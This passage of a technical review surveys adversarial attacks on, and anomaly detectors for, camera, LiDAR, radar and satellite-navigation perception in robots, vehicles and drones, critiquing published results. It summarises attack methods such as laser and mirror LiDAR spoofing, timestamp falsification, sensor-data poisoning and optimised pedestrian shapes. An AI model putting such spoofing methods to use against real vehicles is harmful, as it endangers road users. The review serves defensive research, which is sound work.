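Flagging images at random would have caught 5%, so the Mahalanobis detector did worse than chance against these attacks. The verifier caught a substantial share, and did about as well against two new attack methods as against the one used in its training. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 22% to 29%. A partial success of this size is compatible with Tramèr's reduction, unlike many earlier claims.

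The benefit came from training the verifier on attacks, without which its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0%. The result therefore supports supervised verifiers but not detectors fitted only to normal data. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used patterns of the classifier's internal activity to guide the training attacks, which made the verifier better at labelling clean images but slightly worse at detection.

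The Euclidean results probably depend on image size. Changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8 levels gives a distance of 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows larger changes than the verifier was trained on. In a 96 × 96 image, the original size of STL-10 photographs, the same change gives 5.2, so 3.0 is the stricter limit. If the experiments used that size, this would explain why the verifier worked well on STL-10 but barely worked on the other two sets.

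### Rejecting by distance in colour and depth

A simpler detector kept some of its benefit in a system with two sensor channels. In *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) tested a network that processes a colour image and a depth image separately and merges the results into 100 features. They computed the mean feature vector of each class from clean training images. The detector rejects an input whose features lie too far from the mean of its predicted class, with the threshold set to reject 10% of clean training images.

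On photographs of 51 kinds of household object, the undefended network was 95.0% accurate with colour and depth together, 88.7% with colour alone and 82.0% with depth alone. In cluttered indoor scenes, accuracy was 91.5%, 87.0% and 40.4% respectively. Depth alone did badly in these scenes because many of the objects, such as balls and oranges, have almost the same shape.

The extra depth channel gave little protection by itself. A small change to the colour image alone reduced accuracy to zero, whereas an attack on depth alone needed a larger change. Patches on the colour image damaged the combined network almost as much as they did a colour-only network.

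The informed attacker looked for an image that would get a wrong label without being rejected. When allowed large enough changes across the whole image, this attacker still reduced accuracy to zero, but accuracy fell more slowly than without the detector. The same was true of the slower fall under patches of up to 112 × 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. The detector made no notable difference on a colour-only network. Zheng and colleagues plot accuracy under attack without giving values, so the size of the benefit is hard to compare with other studies.

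Their scoring rule also makes the detector look better than it is. A rejected clean image counts as an error, but a rejected attacked image counts as a success, so a detector that rejected everything would score 100% under attack. In the patch test, accuracy rose when the patch was small. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to small patches pushing features away from every class, like the blind-spot examples in the iCub tests. But the scoring rule alone would produce some rise, because images that the detector rejects even when clean count as successes once a patch is added.

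Adversarial training, which adds altered images with correct labels to the training set, improved robustness only slightly, and the detector did better. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training widens the gap between classes by a limited amount, so an attack just beyond that amount succeeds. The detector continues to reject altered images until their features come close to those of the wrong class. The detector also requires much less computation, since it needs only one pass through the training images and no generated attacks.

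The scoring rule favours the detector in this comparison too, because the adversarially trained network can't reject anything. A fairer comparison would let both systems reject 10% of clean images. Zheng and colleagues suggest using the two defences together.

### Attacking the novelty detector directly

The attacks described so far had to fool both a classifier and a detector. When a novelty detector works alone, for instance to spot intruders on video, an attacker only has to fool the detector. Lo and colleagues altered normal images to raise an autoencoder's reconstruction error and abnormal images to lower it. They changed each pixel value by at most 2 to 25 of 255 levels, depending on the data.

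The table gives AUROC, averaged over classes or product categories where the data set has several. For the transferred attack, the attacker used a different novelty detector to compute the attack and had no access to the one under test.

| Data | No attack | Direct attack | Transferred attack | Direct attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96.4% | 5.1% | 79.0% | 70.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 89.2% | 8.8% | 56.2% | 61.3% |
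| CIFAR-10 photographs | 55.0% | 3.4% | 22.7% | 24.6% |
| MVTec-AD factory products | 66.7% | 3.2% | 59.5% | 24.3% |
| ShanghaiTech street video | 52.3% | 3.4% | 22.0% | 22.3% |

Six other autoencoder-based detectors also did far worse under direct attack. The test is harsher than many real situations because it alters normal inputs to look abnormal and abnormal inputs to look normal. An attacker who only wants to hide something would leave normal inputs alone, so AUROC would fall less.

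The defence in the last column rebuilds each of the autoencoder's internal codes from only a few principal components learned from normal data. This removes much of the attacker's change, and the decoder tends to turn every input into something normal, which keeps the reconstruction error high for abnormal inputs. The autoencoder loses little accuracy because it has to represent only normal data, while a classifier would lose details it needs to distinguish classes.

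Combining the defence with adversarial training raised AUROC under attack on MNIST to 70.6%, from 35.7% with adversarial training alone. It also slightly improved detection on unaltered digits. On the three more realistic data sets, AUROC under attack stayed below 25%, so the detector still ranked most pairs of inputs the wrong way round. Lo and colleagues also designed two attacks against the defence itself, and neither did better than the ordinary attack. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because both attacks added a second goal in a weighted sum, which can waste an attacker's budget.

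### Tampering with the normal data

An attacker may be able to tamper with the training data before the detector is in service. Engineers also retrain many detectors regularly because normal data change over time, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to add false examples. *Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who moves anomalies part of the way towards normal data and adds them to the training set. The detector treats them as normal, so its boundary shifts outwards and it later accepts real anomalies.

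The parameter ν caps the share of training points outside the boundary, which limits how many of an attacker's points the detector can exclude. If ν is 1% and the attacker supplies 5% of the training data, at least four fifths of the attacker's points must end up inside. A higher ν would let the detector exclude more of them, but it would also exclude more normal data.

As a defence, Weerasinghe and colleagues propose projecting the data onto random directions that the attacker doesn't know, and choosing a projection that packs the training data closely together. They hope that this will hide the attacker's distortions among normal points, but acknowledge that some projections make normal and abnormal data overlap. They report no detection rates. Instead, they prove a bound on the vector w that defines the boundary, where r is the number of projected dimensions:

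‖w without tampering‖ ≤ ‖w with tampering‖ + 3√r/2.

If the offset stays the same, a longer w means a narrower margin between the normal data and the origin. However, the bound is uninformative because it holds whatever the attacker does. Each entry of the projected data is a cosine between −1 and 1, and w is a weighted average of the rows, so its length can never exceed √r. The study therefore gives stronger evidence for the weakness than for the remedy.

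### What a physical channel takes away

Most of these attackers could set every input value exactly and compute gradients through the detector. Someone who works with printed patches, mirrors or lasers usually can't do either. Lo and colleagues' results suggest that, on some data, attacks are much weaker without access to the detector. The transferred attack barely affected detection of faulty factory products, while the direct attack ruined it. But on CIFAR-10, even the transferred attack reduced AUROC to 22.7%.

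Limiting where the attacker could make changes helped much less. In another test by Lo and colleagues, the attacker could alter only a one-pixel-wide border, though by much larger amounts. With access to gradients, the attacker still reduced AUROC on MNIST to 1.4%.

Some evidence from patch attacks is more favourable to detectors. *SpaNN* (2025) tests a patch detector against an attacker who can vary how much weight to put on evading it. As that weight increased, the patch lost its effect on object recognition faster than the detector lost its ability to find the patch. Zheng and colleagues' patches were also stronger than most printed ones would be, because each was optimised for a single image, whereas a printed patch has to work from many distances and angles. Zheng and colleagues left the depth channel unchanged because altering it would require building a physical object.

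LiDAR attackers may not need gradients. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that a roadside laser can add thousands of points per frame, enough to form the shape of an object, using only publicly available scan patterns. The attacker still has to synchronise the laser with the sensor, and imperfect timing could leave a trace. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes mirrors that need no synchronisation because they redirect the LiDAR's own beam. They can hide real objects or create plausible false ones.

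A test of a LiDAR detector should express the attacker's budget as the laser's power and timing accuracy, the number of points it can add, its distance from the vehicle and how many attempts the attacker gets. Brightness levels are a poor way to express this budget.

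## Experiments that compare sensors with one another

A laser that adds a false car to a LiDAR point cloud leaves the camera image unchanged. If the false points have the shape and density of a real car, a LiDAR novelty detector scores them as normal. The camera's detector raises no alarm either, because the unaltered image shows an empty road. A cross-sensor check can catch this attack because the car appears in the LiDAR data but not in the camera image.

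Suppose the false car is 1.8 metres wide and appears 20 metres ahead. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it should be 1.8 × 1,000/20 = 90 pixels wide in the camera image. Assume the camera network detects 98% of real cars of that size and reports a car on empty road 1% of the time. A rule that flags every car detected by the LiDAR but not by the camera then catches 99% of false cars and wrongly flags 2% of real ones.

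Engineers can also compare distances. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* proposes, but does not test, dividing the difference between two distance estimates by their combined uncertainty:

|d₁ − d₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂).

If the camera network estimates that the nearest surface in that direction is 60 ± 6 metres away and the LiDAR measures 20 ± 0.1 metres, the result is 6.6. For a real car that the camera network places at 22 ± 2 metres, the result is about 1.

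Neither rule identifies the faulty sensor, because a patch that hides a real car from the camera causes the same contradiction as a false car in the LiDAR data. A third sensor can show which one is at fault. If the radar receives no echo from 20 metres, the LiDAR is probably wrong.

### A shared space for different sensors

Comparing boxes or distances requires each sensor to measure the same quantity. *Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion* (Roheda, Krim and Riggan, 2019) avoided this requirement by translating every channel into a shared feature space. Its main data came from seismic, acoustic and imaging sensors in a field where people walked and vehicles drove past.

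One network per sensor turns its data into a vector. A discriminator network is trained to identify which sensor each vector came from, while the sensor networks are trained to make their vectors indistinguishable to it. Roheda and colleagues also penalise ‖ZₗZₘ − ZₘZₗ‖², where Zₗ and Zₘ are the final matrices of two sensors' networks. When this difference is zero, the matrices share eigenvectors, so the penalty encourages the networks to use the same coordinates. Because the sensors measure partly different things, each has a selection matrix that picks out the shared features relevant to it.

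The system has two tests for damage. The first is a vote, in which a sensor counts as damaged if its vector is far from those of about half or more of the other sensors, while the others agree. The vote can identify at most one damaged sensor out of three, and none out of two. The second test compares a sensor's vector with clusters of vectors from the training data. It is in effect a per-channel novelty detector in the shared space, so its result doesn't depend on how many other sensors have failed. The system then replaces a damaged sensor's features with ones rebuilt from the working sensors.

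With all sensors working, the system classified 97.8% of the field data correctly, compared with 93.6% for the seismic sensor alone. Simply joining the sensors' features gave 88.1%, which was worse than using only the seismic or only the imaging sensor. When the researchers added Gaussian noise, the system's accuracy fell more slowly than that of earlier fusion methods.

In the field-data tests, however, the noise affected two of the three sensors at once, which is more than the vote can handle, and the sensors' weights came from the comparison with training data. The results therefore support a per-channel test in a shared space but provide little evidence about the vote, for which the paper gives no detection rate. Roheda and colleagues didn't test attacks, and they chose a different threshold for each noise level, so a system in service would first have to estimate the noise level.

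### Training a network to find the odd channel

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on models with three input channels. One of its data sets was KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, where the inputs were the colour image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map computed from stereo cameras.

A fixed network computes features zᵢ for each of the k channels. The odd-one-out network o takes all the features and returns k + 1 probabilities, one for each channel being the perturbed one and one for all channels being clean. Training minimises

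−E[log o(z)ₖ₊₁ + Σᵢ log o(zᵢ*, z₋ᵢ)ᵢ],

where zᵢ* stands for the features of channel i under attack and z₋ᵢ for the clean features of the other channels. The first term rewards the network for recognising clean inputs, and the second for naming the attacked channel.

The model also has k + 1 small fusion networks. Network eᵢ leaves out channel i, and eₖ₊₁ uses every channel. The fused result is

Σᵢ eᵢ(z) · o(z)ᵢ,

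with the sum running from 1 to k + 1. If o gives a 90% probability that the camera is the odd channel, the fusion without the camera gets 90% of the weight. Training adds the ordinary task error on clean and attacked inputs to the loss. The feature networks stay as they are, so on KITTI only 3.3% of the model's parameters need training.

The table gives average precision for detecting cars. In each of the last three columns, the attacker altered one channel with ten steps of projected gradient descent.

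| Fusion | No attack | Colour image | LiDAR depth | Stereo depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features, ordinary training | 93.5% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Gated fusion, trained on attacks | 89.4% | 57.2% | 46.5% | 41.6% |
| Odd-one-out | 90.6% | 85.1% | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Only the two clean channels | – | 90.4% | 93.2% | 92.8% |

The ordinary model failed when one channel was attacked, even though the other two were clean. Averaging the outputs of three separate models, a simple form of late fusion, did almost as badly. The odd-one-out design performed within 3 to 6 percentage points of a model that was given the identity of the attacked channel so it could ignore it.

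The defence beat the best earlier robust method by 19.7 to 48.2 percentage points across cars, pedestrians and cyclists. It gained 7.8 to 25.2 points for recognising actions in kitchen videos from images, motion and sound, and 1.6 to 6.7 points for judging the sentiment of film reviews. The attacks were appropriately designed with full knowledge of the defended model, but their ten steps are a short search.

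The network finds the odd channel more reliably when the channels have more in common. On KITTI, it was right for 96.2% of clean inputs and for 93.5% to 98.2% of attacked ones. On the kitchen videos, it was right for only 66.8% of clean inputs, so it wrongly named a faulty channel in a third of them. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to images, motion and sound overlapping less than a camera image and two depth maps of the same street.

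Some of the overlap between KITTI's channels would not help detect attacks in practice, because the stereo depth map and the colour image both come from cameras. A sticker or a bright light could corrupt both, and the intact LiDAR channel might then look anomalous because it disagrees with them.

The researchers also tried comparing the separate models' outputs, such as box positions, instead of their features. This lowered the detection rate in every case, to between 41% and 56% on the kitchen videos. The box-matching rule for the false car is easy to understand, but it probably discards information that would help find the fault.

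The odd-one-out network is not a pure novelty detector, because it is trained on perturbed inputs labelled with the attacked channel. Its detection rates are for small digital changes and may not carry over to fog or a spoofed object.

### Checking that two streams match in time

Genuine sensor data can still mislead if they arrive late. A fusion program typically pairs each camera image with the LiDAR scan whose timestamp is closest, so an attacker with access to the vehicle's network can falsify the timestamps to pair an old scan with a new image. *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) reports that a LiDAR delay of a single frame reduced the average precision of car detection by up to 88.5%. Per-channel detectors that judge each frame separately would miss this attack because every image and scan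 is real.

The researchers' detector, AION, looks for mismatched content. A shared network maps each camera image and LiDAR scan to a vector, and Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and scan j. A later version, described in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, trains the network to minimise

Σᵢ (Sᵢᵢ − 1)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ max(0, Sᵢⱼ)² · tanh(|i − j|/τ).

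The first sum makes simultaneous pairs similar. The second makes other pairs dissimilar, with a smaller penalty for frames close together in time, since these look alike.

In operation, AION fills a small table with the similarities between the latest images and scans, three of each in the main tests. An algorithm called dynamic time warping then finds the path through the table with the highest total similarity. In normal driving, this path follows the diagonal, where each image is paired with the scan from the same moment. A delay moves the path off the diagonal and lowers the total, which raises the anomaly score.

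AION needs no attacked data, because its mismatched training pairs are genuine frames from different moments and its threshold comes from normal driving. It is therefore a novelty detector for the relation between two channels. The odd-one-out network might be trained the same way, with a channel from another scene in place of an attacked one, though it would learn to detect large mismatches more readily than small digital changes.

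The tests used KITTI and nuScenes, another set of driving recordings, with seven patterns of delay such as frozen frames, random jitter and slow drift. When the delays affected one sensor, AUROC was between 92% and 98%. When they affected both sensors, it was between 87% and 94% for five of the patterns. It was about 51% for reversed frame order and, for frozen frames, 13% on KITTI and 10% on nuScenes. The paper's headline average of 92% for attacks on both sensors leaves out these last two patterns, and including them lowers it to 75%.

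An AUROC of 10% means that AION nearly always rated the frozen streams as more normal than real driving. If both sensors repeat the same moment, every image matches every scan, just as it would for a car parked in an empty street. The paper suggests adding inertial sensors or data from the vehicle's own network, which could reveal that the wheels are turning while the scene is frozen.

With six cameras and a LiDAR, AION added about 3.3 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. A perception system running at 10 to 20 frames a second has 50 to 100 milliseconds to process each frame.

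### Which channel to watch most closely

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* measured how much worse five fusion algorithms perform when the data from one of their two sensors is perturbed. Two of the algorithms detect objects and three estimate depth. The eight camera perturbations were three kinds of blur that resemble the effect of a dirty lens, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar perturbations were falsified distances, removed points, and added false points.

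The table compares the strongest vertical motion blur with the strongest version of each radar perturbation. It gives the change in average precision for the object detectors and in average error for the depth estimators.

| Algorithm | Motion blur | Radar distances off by 200% | 70% of radar points removed | 50% false radar points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, objects | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
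| CRN, objects | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA, depth | +175% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave, depth | +412% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN, depth | +333% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

The camera supplies dense data, while the radar supplies a few points, which the algorithms filter heavily. The object detectors generally propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that fit those proposals, so a false radar point in empty space has little effect.

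The 25% loss may understate the damage to object detection, because the researchers altered only the front camera's images and the nuScenes cars have six cameras. All eight camera perturbations reduced each detector's precision to almost the same level. That level may be the precision that remains when the front view contributes almost nothing and the other five views are intact.

The comparison is limited because no common scale relates the size of a blur to a share of radar points, and because the radar changes were not optimised to fool the algorithms. A spoofer who places a few false points exactly where the camera network already weakly detects an object could do more harm than these tests measured.

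For systems like these, engineers should focus most of their detection effort on the camera, which Gupta and Passerone also rate as the easiest of the three main sensors to attack. But the most sensitive channel varies with the model and the task. In Shahriar and colleagues' delay experiments, object detection depended heavily on the LiDAR, while tracking depended on the camera. A three-frame camera delay lowered tracking accuracy by 73%. Engineers can find their own system's weak point by perturbing each channel in turn.

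The less important channel still needs some protection if it serves as a reference. An attacker who falsifies the radar data can make the radar contradict the camera, and a system that responds by disregarding the camera loses its better sensor.

### When the channels agree on something false

Cross-sensor checks assume that an attacker can't make several sensors produce false readings that agree. Shahriar and colleagues list earlier attacks that break this assumption. In one, the attacker adds false LiDAR points along the camera's line of sight to a plausible region of the image, so the projected points appear to match the image. In another, a specially shaped object fools a system that combines camera and LiDAR data.

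Li, Du and colleagues (2026) report an example of the second kind in *Agent-OBJ*. In simulated scenes based on nuScenes, they placed a computer-generated pedestrian in front of the car and searched for versions that would be missed by both a camera detector and a detector combining camera and LiDAR. Both missed the optimised pedestrian in 64% of trials, compared with 1% for an ordinary generated pedestrian. The optimised pedestrian also worked against detectors not used in the search, with joint success rates of 54% to 66%.

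The combined detector missed the pedestrian in 96% of trials and the camera detector missed it in 68%, so having two sensors didn't help the combined detector. The two detectors disagreed in 36% of trials, and comparing their outputs would have raised an alarm in those. But they also disagreed in 23% of trials with the ordinary generated pedestrian, so disagreement was only a weak sign of an attack.

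In this case, the LiDAR correctly measures the object's position and the camera correctly records its appearance. Only the classification fails, so a check on the raw data would find agreement. The object still reflects laser pulses, however, so a planner that avoids any solid object in the road, whatever its class, could be safe even when both detectors miss the pedestrian.

A per-channel detector would raise an alarm only if the object looked unusual in one sensor's data. Li and colleagues made an alarm less likely by keeping the pedestrian's shape close to those of about 71,000 real pedestrians in LiDAR data. They measured closeness by the distance to the most similar real example, which is the score of a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. The average distance was 0.12, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary generated pedestrian. Without this constraint, the joint success rate rose to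 80%, but the distance rose to 0.36.

A per-channel LiDAR detector would therefore have been much more likely to detect the unconstrained object than the constrained one. Forcing the attacker to stay near normal data lowered the attack's success rate by 16 percentage points but didn't stop the attack. The study didn't report the spread of the distances or run a novelty detector, so we don't know how many of the constrained objects such a detector would have flagged. The constraint applied to the shape but not the clothing, so a camera detector might have had an easier task.

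Other coordinated attacks could leave traces in a single channel. Points injected by a laser may have the wrong spacing, or lack the shadow that a real object leaves in the point cloud behind it. A printed patch often has colours and textures that are rare on real roads. Replayed recordings are harder to detect because each frame is normal and the channels agree. Per-channel detectors can find only the jumps at the start and end of the replay.

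### What each approach needs

Cross-sensor checks depend on calibration. Suppose a knock turns the camera by 1°. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, every box projected from the LiDAR then moves sideways by about 17.5 pixels. The car at 20 metres is 90 pixels wide, so the overlap between its camera and LiDAR boxes is still 67% of their combined area. At 60 metres the car is only 30 pixels wide, and the overlap falls to 26%. A check that requires 50% would reject every correctly detected car of this width beyond about 34 metres. Per-channel detectors would raise no false alarms from the knock, but they also wouldn't detect it, even though it harms the fusion.

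Sensors can't check each other if their views don't overlap. A rear camera and a forward radar, for example, don't cover the same objects. A per-channel detector avoids this problem because it needs only its own sensor. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026), from GuardAI, a European project on the security of AI in vehicles and drones, describes another option for a single camera. One network draws labeled boxes around objects and a second labels every pixel. The check measures how often the most common pixel label inside a box matches the box's label.

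Attacks often lowered this agreement considerably, even when detection accuracy stayed fairly high. But each attack targeted only one of the two tasks. An attacker who controls the image controls the input to both networks and could try to fool both at once. The researchers leave that test for later.

A map can also replace a second sensor. In the same report, a drone checks its satellite-navigation position by matching its camera image to a satellite photograph. In three examples with simulated errors, matching reduced the position error from 7.5 to 5.6 metres, from 7.3 to 0.9 and from 8.7 to 3.3. According to Pikoulis and colleagues, spoofing can shift a position by 5 to 15 metres without triggering standard checks. Matching left an error of up to 5.6 metres, so an alarm threshold would have to be higher than that, and shifts below the threshold would go undetected. The method also fetches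 the photograph for the area around the reported position, so after a very large shift it would search the wrong area. The failed match could then serve as a warning.

When a channel is missing, per-channel detectors on the other sensors still work, but a cross-sensor check may no longer be able to tell which sensor is wrong, because going from three channels to two leaves no majority. Adding channels and pairwise comparisons brings back the problem of accumulating false alarms.

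When two sensors disagree, the natural way to identify the attacked one is to check which channel has raised an alarm. If the camera and radar disagree and only the camera's anomaly score is high, the camera is more likely to be the one under attack. This fails against an attack that looks normal in its own channel, like the false car in the LiDAR data. The camera-radar study suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and checking which sensor departs from the prediction, but leaves this untested too. Identifying the attacked sensor matters for any fallback. GuardAI, for instance, is also working on infrared as a substitute for an attacked colour camera, which helps only if the system can tell that the colour camera is the one to replace.

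Two studies use both approaches on the same data, though neither compares their detection rates. Roheda and colleagues describe the vote and the comparison with training data for a single system. *RobustA*, by AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues (2025), concerns violent events in videos with sound. Its event detector learns from labelled videos and works in a feature space shared by images and sound. A separate Gaussian mixture, fitted only to clean features, lowers the weight of a channel whose features look unusual.

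The researchers plot this comparison for three kinds of corruption. In all three, the shared space with equal weights did better than ordinary joined features, and the mixture did better still. This suggests that adding a per-channel score to a shared representation helps, although the shared space doesn't directly test whether image and sound agree.

The results also show when dropping a channel helps. With the images corrupted in every test video, average precision was 72.4% over eight kinds of corruption, compared with 67.2% when the images were missing, so even damaged images were worth keeping. With corrupted sound, average precision was 68.6%, compared with 72.6% without sound. AlMarri and colleagues' system would therefore have done better to ignore the damaged sound.

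## Trials with real robots, drones and vehicles

A novelty detector can determine when a robot driving into thick smoke should stop relying on its LiDAR. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, tested this on a ground robot in an underground tunnel without satellite signals. The robot tracks its position by odometry (adding up its movements since the start). It keeps two estimates, one from LiDAR and inertial sensors and one from radar and inertial sensors. It normally uses the LiDAR estimate, because LiDAR gives finer detail, and switches to the radar estimate when the detector raises an alarm.

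### A LiDAR detector in a smoke-filled tunnel

The detector works on twelve features for each LiDAR scan:

- Six spatial features describe where the points lie: the number of points, the number of 3-metre cubes that contain any, and the mean, median, standard deviation and interquartile range of the point density in those cubes.
- Two describe the strength of the reflections, by their median and interquartile range.
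- Two describe motion: how far the centre of the point cloud has moved since the last scan, and how fast the robot is turning.
- One is the age of the latest scan.
- One is the distance between the LiDAR and radar position estimates, which amounts to a cross-sensor check inside the detector.

An autoencoder built for sequences reconstructs these features over a window of 100 scans, or 20 seconds at about five scans a second. Mukherjee and colleagues trained it on a single run in clear air and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the reconstruction errors on that run. They compared this threshold with the average of the latest 50 errors, which covers about 10 seconds, so that a brief peak would not cause a switch.

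The autoencoder runs only when a new scan arrives. If the LiDAR stops sending scans, the anomaly score stays at its last value, even if that value was normal. A separate timer therefore switches the robot to radar once the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old (about seven missed scans).

The trial had four runs, on a P-shaped route and through a round tunnel, each once in clear air and once in dense artificial smoke. The robot stayed on LiDAR throughout both clear runs. But the clear P-shaped run was also the training run, so only the clear tunnel run tested for false alarms on new data. After a period T without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T, at 95% confidence. If the clear tunnel run took as long as the smoky P-shaped one, roughly 276 seconds, that upper limit is about 39 false alarms an hour.

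In the smoky P-shaped run, LiDAR scans kept arriving but got steadily worse. The robot switched to radar at 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the LiDAR data went stale. The unused LiDAR estimate later drifted by kilometres. In the smoky round tunnel, the scans eventually stopped. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what triggered the switch there. A figure caption attributes it to the timer, but the text puts the switch at about 35 seconds and the loss of scans at about 90, in which case the autoencoder must have triggered it.

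### Which features mattered

The researchers then removed groups of features, retrained the autoencoder and repeated the analysis of the smoky P-shaped run. For the last row, they kept the original autoencoder and disabled only the timer. The last column gives the root-mean-square distance between the system's position output and the radar estimate.

| Removed | Switch to radar | Lead before LiDAR went stale | Share of run on radar | Distance from radar estimate |
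|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0 s | 52.0 s | 71.8% | 1.11 m |
| Spatial features | 125.0 s | 5.0 s | 54.7% | 1.99 m |
| LiDAR-radar distance | 78.3 s | 51.7 s | 71.5% | 1.13 m |
| Motion features | 74.4 s | 55.6 s | 72.9% | 1.06 m |
| Reflection strength | 80.1 s | 49.9 s | 71.9% | 2.12 m |
| Timer | 76.7 s | 53.3 s | 72.1% | 1.10 m |

Without the spatial features, the switch came 47 seconds later. Removing the cross-sensor feature made almost no difference, so in this run the detector could have worked with LiDAR and motion data alone.

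Small differences in the table are probably meaningless. The table shows the switch happening 1.3 seconds earlier with the timer disabled, but removing one of two possible triggers can't make the first alarm earlier, so something else must vary between the analyses by at least that much.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a smaller set of features can improve localization, since the version without motion features agreed best with radar.

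The last column can't support the claim, because after a switch the system outputs the radar estimate, and the distance between the two is zero. An earlier switch therefore lowers the figure almost automatically, and a robot that used radar from the start would score zero. Only the version without reflection strength doesn't fit this pattern, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Nobody knows whether 78 seconds was the right time to switch, because there was no independent measurement of the robot's position in the tunnel. The last column of the table implies that the LiDAR and radar estimates were, very roughly, 2 metres apart on average in the first 78 seconds and 4 metres apart between 78 and 125 seconds, compared with 6.5 centimetres in clear air. The error of several kilometres came later, so switching at 125 seconds would also have avoided it. Depending on which estimate was right, switching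 at 78 seconds either prevented an error of about 4 metres or gave up the better sensor 47 seconds too soon.

The trial involved smoke and no attacker. A half-second laser attack would alter two or three of the 100 scans in a window, and the averaging would dilute its effect further. An attacker who added points gradually and kept their density normal might not raise the score.

### Drones with false satellite positions

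Spoofing trials on drones involve attackers, but the best-known recent results come from detectors trained on attacks. Harrison (2026), in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*, reports that a team at East Texas A&M University used recordings of 96 real drone flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled satellite-navigation spoofing. The attacks gave the drone either one fixed false location or false coordinates that changed over time.

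The team compared eight models that used the drone's speed, direction and elapsed time, but no satellite-navigation data. A drone that acts on a false position changes course, so a model can detect the attack from the drone's movements without using position data.

The best models were pretrained on large collections of other time series. The researchers then trained a classifier on top of them to label short stretches of flight as normal or abnormal. This makes the detector supervised, so its results don't show how well a novelty detector would do on the same flights.

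One pre-trained model, Chronos, scored 97.5% from only ten consecutive readings, on a measure that combines the share of abnormal stretches caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The team tested it on 22 complete flights kept out of training. Neighbouring stretches of a flight are so similar that splitting them between training and test data would have inflated the score. But the test flights came from the same data set as the training flights, and probably contained the same two kinds of attack.

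The score is also a poor guide to false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose half the test stretches were abnormal and the detector caught 97.5% of them, with 97.5% of its alerts correct. Its false-alarm rate would be 2.5%, or 90 false alarms an hour at one check a second. *Trajectory-Driven Intelligent System for UAV Location Integrity Checks*, Shin's thesis from the same university, reports a false-alarm rate below 1% with a similar approach, and classification performance of up to 98.9%. At one check a second, even a 1% rate would mean 36 false alarms an hour.

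*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) notes the usual weakness of supervised detectors against new attacks and adds that a drone may have little time to gather evidence before it must act. This would rule out a 20-second window like the tunnel robot's in many situations. The paper's own method detects abrupt changes in the values that a drone's learned controller assigns to possible actions.

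*Unsupervised Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle with Less Labeling Effort* (2020) describes a novelty detector for drones, trained only on data from a benign flight. The researchers tested it on two logs, one with satellite-navigation spoofing and one with a denial-of-service attack. Each test included normal flight before the attack began. They concluded that reconstruction error could reveal an intrusion. The three logs show that an attack can raise this error, but they are too few to measure how often wind, a new route or a different drone would also raise it.

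### The supply of real flights

Small data sets have held this research back. *Predicting UAV Type* (2024) describes earlier work on flight anomalies that used two public data sets, one with 47 flights and the other with a single flight. In *UAV Attack Dataset*, Whelan, Sangarapillai and colleagues say that researchers in many areas have difficulty running spoofing and jamming experiments. Their data set includes simulated attacks as well as live flights, and they warn that the simulated data are less accurate.

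*UAV-SEAD* (2026) provides 1,396 real flight logs, totalling over 52 hours, from drones with various sensors flown indoors and outdoors. The anomalies occurred naturally during the flights and include mechanical and electrical problems and errors in position or altitude.

This is enough data for a useful test of false alarms. In the earlier example with one attacked frame in 100,000, half the alarms would be real if the detector falsely flagged one frame every three hours. At that rate, it would raise about 17 false alarms in 52 hours of normal flight, enough to measure the rate at least roughly, although normal flights make up only part of the total. The average flight lasts just over two minutes, so a detector that needs 20 seconds to fill its first window would miss about 15% of it.

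Natural faults can't replace attacks in tests of a detector, because an attacker can choose the size and timing of an error. Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026) describes GTF-MAD, a detector designed to catch both sudden and slow attacks on a drone's sensors. In tests on a quadrotor, its best F1 score was 99.71%, for bias attacks, which add a false offset to the readings. Its scores on other attacks may be considerably lower.

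*A Real Time Lightweight Onboard Security Framework for UAVs* describes a simple rule that runs entirely on the drone and checks for inconsistent velocities. It needs no training data, and the reason for each alarm is obvious. Like the East Texas models, the rule depends on motion data that the attacker hasn't altered, so someone who can also bias the inertial sensors could make the false movement look consistent.

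### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures the disparity d, the number of pixels by which the point has shifted. For cameras a distance B apart with a focal length of f pixels, the distance to the point is

Z = fB/d.

With f = 1,000 and B = 0.12 metres, an obstacle 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the obstacle has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a stripe in one image matches several stripes in the other almost equally well. If the software picks a stripe next to the correct one, the disparity becomes 8 or 16 pixels, and the obstacle appears to be 15 or 7.5 metres away.

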